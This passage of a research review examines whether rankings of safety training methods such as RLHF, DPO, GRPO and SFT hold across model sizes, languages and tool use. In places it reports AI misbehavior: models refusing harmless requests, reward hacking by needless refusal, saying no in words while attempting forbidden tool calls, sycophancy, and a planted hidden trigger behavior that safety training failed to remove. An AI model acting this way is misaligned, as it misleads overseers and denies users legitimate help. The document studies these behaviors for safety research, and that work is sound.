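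Predictability depended heavily on the test. Reliable predictions for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, took far less compute than for the other tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even late checkpoints of the large models were barely useful for prediction. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers made two programming tests about 80% predictable, even though the small models could hardly solve any of the problems.

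This last improvement may not work for alignment methods, because some, such as SimPO, can raise the win rate while making the preferred responses less probable. The pass rate over many attempts, or the average score from a separate reward model, would be a safer continuous measure.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why small-model results predict large-model results better on some benchmarks than on others. It divides the spread of scores between models by the variation between the last few checkpoints of a training run. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often results from small models correctly predicted which larger model would score higher. Variation between checkpoints also closely tracked variation between seeds, and measuring it requires no extra training runs. Averaging scores over several checkpoints improved predictions.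 These results come from pretraining too, so a study of alignment methods should check them against a few repeated runs.

The 80% figure may be too optimistic for alignment. Li's five offline methods form ten pairs, and under strict scoring only one pair has the same order at 1.5B and 7B. With flexible scoring at 7B, four pairs do. Five methods are too few to give a general rate, but these results don't support assuming 80%.

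### Choosing the conditions and matching the effort

A study should vary one condition at a time and keep the rest fixed. To test the effect of dataset size, researchers can draw subsets that each contain four times as many pairs as the last, and give both methods the same subsets. They should keep the number of updates the same, because otherwise the larger datasets also get longer training. To test the effect of model size, they should use one model family and update the same share of the weights at every size. Domains have no natural order, so it is enough to compare the methods separately in each, preferably with one task that a program can check and one that people have to judge.

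Each method needs its own tuning at both the smallest and largest conditions. Researchers can reasonably match tuning effort by trying equal numbers of configurations, which favors the method with fewer hyperparameters, or by using equal compute, which favors the method that needs less compute per run. Reporting both shows whether the choice affects the comparison. The same issue arises in training, where Tan and colleagues found that the best group size depended on whether they matched data or compute.

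Researchers should also choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, score the responses with a second rule or an unrelated judge, and report response lengths. Publishing the responses lets others rescore them without retraining the models.

When a study compares more than two methods, the share of pairs in the same order at both scales is a useful summary, as long as the study also gives the number of pairs and leaves out those whose gaps are within the noise. It should also report how many points someone would lose at the large scale by picking the small-scale winner, because swapping two methods that are half a point apart matters much less than missing a 10-point improvement.

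### Estimating a crossing interval

The simplest way to locate a crossing is to fit the gap between the two methods directly. The numbers here are invented and assume five runs of each method at each size, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs.

| Preference pairs | B's score minus A's |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | −3.5 |
| 4,000 | −1.5 |
| 16,000 | +1.0 |
| 64,000 | +3.0 |

The gaps fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of pairs. B gains 2.2 points each time the data quadruples, and the line crosses zero at about 9,400 pairs. The 95% interval for the crossing runs from about 4,000 to 25,000 pairs, the range in which the fitted gap is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

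If the same four gaps came from single runs, the standard errors would be more than twice as large and the interval would include every data size. The graph would look the same, but the data would be compatible with no crossing.

The interval also assumes that the gap follows a straight line, but real learning curves can flatten out. Researchers should fit at least one other formula, such as a power law with a floor for each method, and refit it many times to randomly resampled runs. If the formulas give very different crossing points, they should report the whole range.

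### An affordable study of RLHF and DPO

A small group could afford to run the missing test, which would compare complete RLHF and DPO policies at several dataset sizes. The main task would be summarizing Reddit posts, which has enough human-labeled pairs. The study would use the four sizes in the table above, with a 1.5B policy and a reward model built from the same starting model. RLHF would use GRPO, and DPO would be offline. UltraFeedback would provide the second domain, and a run with a 7B model would test whether the result carries over to a larger model.

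The compute estimate assumes that a 1.5B run takes 1 GPU-hour for DPO and 4 for RLHF, and that a 7B run takes five times as long. At each end of the main curve, RLHF gets 12 settings and DPO gets 48, which takes the same compute. DPO's first 12 settings can also be compared with RLHF's 12, so that both methods have the same number. The other tuning stages keep the four-to-one ratio but use fewer settings.

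| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning on summaries, 1.5B | 120 | 192 |
| Four data sizes, five seeds | 40 | 100 |
| Tuning on chat, 1.5B | 60 | 96 |
| Smallest and largest size on chat, five seeds | 20 | 50 |
| Tuning on summaries, 7B | 30 | 240 |
| Smallest and largest size, 7B, three seeds | 12 | 150 |
| Total | 282 | 828 |

At $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $2,500, plus the cost of judging the responses. Each seed would use a different random subset of the pairs, so the results would reflect variation in both the data and training. Tuning would use separate validation prompts, and the final scores would come from new seeds and about 2,000 test prompts.

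The researchers would state in advance what counts as a reversal, for example that RLHF leads at 1,000 pairs and DPO at 64,000, with both 95% intervals for the gap excluding zero. If scores vary by 2 points between runs, a true gap of about 3.5 points at each size has an 80% chance of passing this test at one size and a 64% chance of passing at both. At 7B, with three seeds, the gap would have to be about 4.6 points for the same chances. The study could therefore find a large reversal but would miss a small one, so finding none would rule out only large ones.

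### Are full curves worth the cost?

One objection is that full curves require too much compute, especially for large models. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 GPU-hours, but their fitted curves predicted the winners no better than a comparison at a single small size. A developer who only needs a good choice on a small budget could reasonably compare the methods once and accept some mistakes.

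But testing a single size cannot reveal a crossing, so researchers get no warning that their choice may be wrong at a larger scale. Measuring the curve also takes only a small share of the compute. In the plan above, the two middle data sizes take 50 of the 828 GPU-hours, while tuning takes 528, much of which a fair comparison at a single size would need anyway. Researchers can save more compute by testing only the smallest and largest sizes first, then adding the middle ones if the order changes.

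The objection is stronger for the largest models, where a developer may be able to afford only one training run. Small experiments cannot rule out a reversal in the ranking between the largest size tested and the size the developer plans to use. Curves from smaller models can still show whether the gap between methods is growing or shrinking. If the leading method's advantage falls steadily with size, a developer could spend part of the budget on one intermediate run of the runner-up before committing to the final run.

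## What reversals mean for conclusions about safety methods

Researchers often test safety training on models much smaller than the ones companies deploy, and mostly in English chat. They may conclude that a method makes a model safer, that it does so by a certain amount, or that it works better than a rival method. The conclusion about a rival method is the easiest to overturn by changing the model, the task or the language.

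### Why a ranking is more fragile than a benefit

Suppose the error for the invented methods A and B is now the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and that the model answers 60% of them before safety training.

| Examples | After A | After B | Reduction from A | Reduction from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 30% | 40% | 30 points | 20 points |
| 400 | 25% | 25% | 35 points | 35 points |
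| 10,000 | 21% | 13% | 39 points | 47 points |

Both methods help at every size. B's benefit more than doubles, and the order of A and B reverses at 400 examples.

Changing the model instead of the amount of data has a similar effect. Suppose a model in one study gives harmful answers to 60% of requests without training, 25% after method A and 28% after method B. Suppose also that on another model, each rate shifts by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the difference between any two rates has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A's benefit of 35 points is about five times this standard deviation, so A will almost certainly still help, typically by 21 to 49 points. But there is a $\Phi(-3/7.1) \approx 34\%$ chance that B will do better than A.

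The argument depends on the sizes of the gaps. A method that helps by only 3 points could easily be useless on the next model, while two methods that differ by 30 points would rarely swap places. Rival methods usually differ less from each other than from no training. In Xu and colleagues' safety tests, for example, PPO's final lead over DPO was less than a tenth of what DPO had gained from better preparation.

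### Is safety data scarce?

If safety pairs are scarce, methods with an explicit reward should in theory have an advantage. Published safety datasets are moderately small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used 42,000 comparisons from people who tried to provoke harmful responses. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign pairs. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 prompts for SFT and 2,000 for reinforcement learning.

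These numbers are all below the 100,000 pairs at which RLHF and DPO crossed in the earlier calculation, though no experiment has confirmed that crossing. Most are at or above the 1,000 examples at which preference training began to show an advantage over SFT. So safety training is in the small-data regime for comparing RLHF with DPO, but probably not for comparing preference training with SFT.

The total number of pairs can also hide shortages. If 10,000 pairs cover 20 kinds of harm equally, each kind has only 500. The shortage is more obvious outside English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes how hard it is to collect any preference pairs in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.

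### Model size

Bai and colleagues reported the best-known reversal with model size. They used RLHF to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless, then tested them on seven sets of questions about language, knowledge and common sense. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of the small models and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. The pattern was the same for programming. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

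Size may not be the only cause. Bai and colleagues collected the feedback mainly with 52B models and acknowledge that the data therefore suited the large models best. Their multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Their preference models, which learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness data, provide more direct evidence of an effect of size. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52B model.

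Later work suggests that safety methods can make even large models less capable. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that RLHF made OpenAI's InstructGPT worse on some public tests, though OpenAI greatly reduced this loss by mixing in pretraining data. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training made reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, safer but worse at reasoning.

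A safety method's effect on reasoning can differ even between models of the same size. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied eight safety methods to Qwen3-8B and to an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All eight raised Qwen3-8B's average reasoning score, but seven of them lowered the distilled model's. Some of the Qwen3-8B gain looks odd, however, because with GRPO it came entirely from one set of science questions, while the other three scores fell slightly.

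The same experiments contain the clearest reversal between safety training methods. ThinkSafe and STAR-1 are forms of SFT on safe reasoning. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Starting model | No safety training | ThinkSafe | STAR-1 | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 5.8 | 24.9 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 5.6 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
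| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 | 39.2 | 49.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 | 24.9 | 14.1 | 13.0 |

ThinkSafe beats GRPO by 14 to 27 points on the Qwen3 models and loses to it by 8 to 12 points on the distilled ones. The two groups overlap in size, so the reversal must come from the starting models or from how well the settings suited them. Training helped in 11 of the 12 cases, but GRPO's effect ranged from a 3-point loss to a 39-point gain. The finding that safety training helps was therefore more consistent than the size of the benefit or the ranking of the methods.

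Changing only the metric reverses the ranking of another pair of methods. The 8B distilled model gives slightly fewer harmful responses when trained with GRPO than with STAR-1, but it also refuses 25.6% of harmless requests, compared with 12.0% with STAR-1. STAR-1 ranks higher on the published average, which counts both kinds of error.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of GRPO's difficulty to groups in which every response is unsafe, which give it nothing to learn from. SFT avoids this problem by supplying a safe response. Their method adds this kind of supervision to GRPO and had the lowest average error on all four models, though they presumably tuned it more carefully than the other methods.

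How much SFT helps also depends on how well the data match the model. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained two models on the STAR-1 data, which came from DeepSeek-R1. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, a distilled DeepSeek model gained 0.39 and IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny gained 0.02, though Granite started from a higher score.

Few studies directly compare SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for harmlessness at several model sizes. Kim and colleagues matched the three for prompts and compute, but only at 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning gave the best balance between safety and needless refusal. SFT with reasoning did better than reinforcement learning without it on one kind of automated attack and worse on another, so their order depended on the test even at one size. In *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which covers only a narrow range of sizes,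 adding a DPO stage after SFT raised a vision-language model's safety by 4.9 points at 3B and 3.8 at 7B.

Canale's preregistered reanalysis of earlier experiments covers a wider range, with text classifiers of about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures the compute needed to bring the success rate of an attack below 10%, and fits

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. On the main task $\alpha$ was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model 100 times as large would then need about 16 times as much compute to defend, while its pretraining takes 100 times as much. Training against a weaker attack never reached the target at any size, so the order of the two training recipes did not change. But the test used the same kind of attack as the stronger recipe, which favored that recipe.

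Canale also planted a hidden behavior in five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it from four of them. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behavior.

### From chat to tools

Refusal in chat doesn't reliably carry over to actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that they sometimes refused a harmful request in words while attempting the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even under system prompts that stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar gap using 2,304 matched prompts, counting only requests that the model had refused in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal drops when tools are merely available and drops further when the model has to act.

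These studies test finished models, so they can't show how much chat training contributed. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tests this more directly by training models to refuse in plain text and then measuring their tool calls. Harmful calls fell in three cases where the model kept its ordinary use of the tool, but some remained. The benefit therefore seems to carry over to tool calls in part, and not in every model, though the study used only one seed and one type of tool.

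The results also show that counting only tool calls can mislead. Of the seven models, Mistral-7B made harmful tool calls least often, on 7.8% of requests. But it often answered harmfully without the tool, so its total rate of harmful responses was 67.2%, the third highest.

The measured loss of usefulness from agent safety training depends on the test. AgentAlign fine-tunes models on examples of safe tool use, and its developers reported little loss. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) repeated the check on Qwen3-4B with harder tasks. The safety training lowered the model's score on multi-turn tool tasks from 64% to 17%.

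None of this work ranks SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning by how well their effects carry over from chat to tool use. *SafeEvolve* (2026) includes SFT and DPO as baselines, but trains both directly on tool tasks.

Two honesty interventions that involve no training show a clear reversal in ranking. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave search agents questions that their sources couldn't answer, so the honest response was to say so. One intervention told the agent in its prompt to abstain in those cases, and the other made the search tool refuse. The table shows how often the agents abstained.

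| Agents | Ordinary tool | Prompt | Tool refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

Tool refusal leads by 51 points in the first group but trails by 14 in the second. Someone who tested only the smaller Qwen model would choose an intervention that does almost nothing for the two Claude 5.5 models. The groups differ in training as well as capability, so size may not be the reason. Another agent, Search-R1, almost never abstained, and its training reward gave no credit for answering "unknown".

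### From English to other languages

Zbib and colleagues trained five models on safety data translated from English into Modern Standard Arabic. They also tested the models on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the models refused before and after SFT.

| Model | Mostly standard Arabic | Arabizi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 → 92.3 | 70.0 → 74.8 |
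| Fanar 9B | 74.7 → 90.0 | 43.8 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 → 92.8 | 83.8 → 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1 → 92.8 | 22.9 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 → 92.4 | 30.0 → 43.3 |

Refusal of harmful Arabizi prompts rose for all five models, but by only 36% to 79% as much as on the main test. There were only 210 of these prompts, so the smaller gains are uncertain for any one model. Llama may not have improved, because its refusal rate rose more on harmless Arabizi prompts (7.5 points) than on harmful ones.

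Adding DPO after SFT made Qwen2.5 7B refuse fewer prompts and Llama refuse more. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful prompts and from 18.6% to 13.7% on harmless ones. Llama's rose from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful prompts and from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless ones. Researchers who measured only harmful prompts would conclude that DPO improves on SFT for Llama and makes Qwen worse, and those who measured only harmless prompts would conclude the reverse.

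In the results of *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), low-resource languages don't consistently favor either SFT or DPO. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests less often after SFT than after DPO in six languages, but more often in two low-resource ones (in one of them, 35.9% after SFT and 23.2% after DPO). That result alone would suggest that language caused the reversal, but on a second benchmark SFT was slightly ahead in both of those languages. Another model gave harmful responses about twice as often after DPO as after SFT in the worst of the low-resource languages (68.2% against 33.6%).

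MPO, a method designed for transfer between languages, may do better than RLHF and DPO. It trains a model so that the gap between its rewards for safe and unsafe responses in other languages matches the gap in its strongest language. The literature review reports that it outperformed both methods across languages. But *MPO* (2025) found no effective improvement when the gap to match came from Arabic, Swahili or Bengali, so its advantage depends on the model already being safe in one language.

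### Images and rewards that models can exploit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that see an image and must decide whether to answer a question about it or refuse. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without doing the task better. These models did so mostly by refusing harmless questions. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged which responses were reward hacking.

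One experiment compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO using a deliberately bad reward. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for similar wording and −1 for anything else, whatever the image showed. Qwen3-VL was trained on 500 examples with each algorithm and tested on another 500.

| Algorithm | Hacking at 2B | At 4B | At 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
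| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

(For GRPO and RLOO, the ranges cover all three sizes.)

Yao and colleagues call this a ranking inversion. DAPO's 22-point improvement is much too large to be sampling error. Its lead over GRPO at 8B is less certain, at between 2.5 and 7.5 points with a standard error of about 3, and they describe the two as comparable. GRPO's clear lead at 2B therefore shrinks to nearly a tie rather than reversing. DAPO and RLOO start level and then separate, which isn't a reversal either.

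The paper's explanations for the ranking are plausible but untested. One is that GRPO weakens the effect of extreme rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight responses earns 5 and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 2.6 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other seven. But a larger advantage acts much like a higher learning rate, and the algorithms were run with the same settings, so a lower rate for RLOO might have removed part of the gap. Another explanation is that DAPO improved results because it has separate limits on raising and lowering probabilities, but the published settings list only one limit for it.

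The comparison of reward designs used GRPO on models with up to 32B parameters. An outcome-only reward measured little more than whether the model refused. An answer-aware reward also compared the response with a reference answer. A third design added points when a keyword search found mentions of things visible in the image.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
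| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Answer-aware with image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The rewards rank in the same order at all four model sizes. The gap between the last two is within sampling error at any single size, since the test had 320 examples, but it has the same sign each time. A small experiment would have picked the right reward for the large model but overestimated its advantage, because the gap between the first two rewards shrinks from 17 points to 6 as the model grows.

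On questions about charts, adding visual evidence lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a more reliable check, since a large model, rather than a keyword search, judged the evidence. But the task changed along with the checker, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### What small-scale safety research is good for

The best argument for small-scale work is that a mechanism can carry over to larger models even when a ranking doesn't. For example, GRPO's difficulty with groups of responses that are all unsafe follows from its formula, so it can arise at any model size. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that safety training changed a 1B model's weights in the same geometric pattern whether it used SFT or DPO.

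Nawal and colleagues rewrote parts of harmful requests to test what makes various models call a tool. Replacing the requested action with something neutral changed the rate of calls by 19 points on average, and replacing the topic changed it by 8. The action mattered more than the topic or the level of detail in six of seven open models, and also in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the open models, the effect ranged from −6 to 40 points. Someone designing a safeguard could use the finding that the action usually matters most without trusting any one of those numbers.

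The case against relying on small models is that developers use papers to choose methods as well as to learn about mechanisms, and they adopt the method that performed best. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple and reduces general ability only slightly. A mistaken estimate of that reduction can therefore change which technique they use. Bai and colleagues would have had reason to reject RLHF if they had seen only the results from their small models. AgentAlign's original test could have led a developer to deploy an agent that had lost most of its ability to use tools.

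Choosing the wrong method also matters more when a model has many users. Over 10 million harmful requests, a harmful-answer rate that is 3 percentage points higher means 300,000 more harmful answers.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different claims. It is reasonable to use small models to discover why a method fails and to show that a large benefit exists, but they are a poor basis for choosing between methods that score within a few points of each other. The results on Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models show that even a lead of 14 points or more can reverse.

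### What a paper should report

| Claim about larger models | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The method helps | An untrained baseline at several sizes, with harmful answers and needless refusals reported separately |
| It helps by a certain amount | The trend with size and its uncertainty, and the amount and source of the safety data |
| It beats a rival | The gap at each size, with repeated runs and separate tuning for both methods |

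A paper making any of these claims should name the model that wrote the training responses, since data from a 52B model may suit a 52B policy best. It should measure usefulness on tasks hard enough to reveal a loss. For agents, it should count harm both with and without a tool call. It should also check its judges in each language. In Zbib and colleagues' audit, the automatic judge was right only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi, compared with 87.5% to 95% on other forms of Arabic.

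Comparing methods with safety scores near zero requires a large test set. On one benchmark that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used, the two best methods scored 0.32% and 0.00% on Qwen3-4B. The difference appears to be one response in about 313. A method that produces no harmful responses in 313 attempts could still have a true rate of almost 1%.

Canale's protocol sets a stricter standard for claims about trends. It requires at least five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range, all trained with the same recipe. A conclusion counts only if it holds for two measures of effort and two ways of evaluating the model. Canale's experiments met only part of this standard. In the larger one, seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were not enough to determine whether the effort needed to correct sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, grows more slowly than model size.
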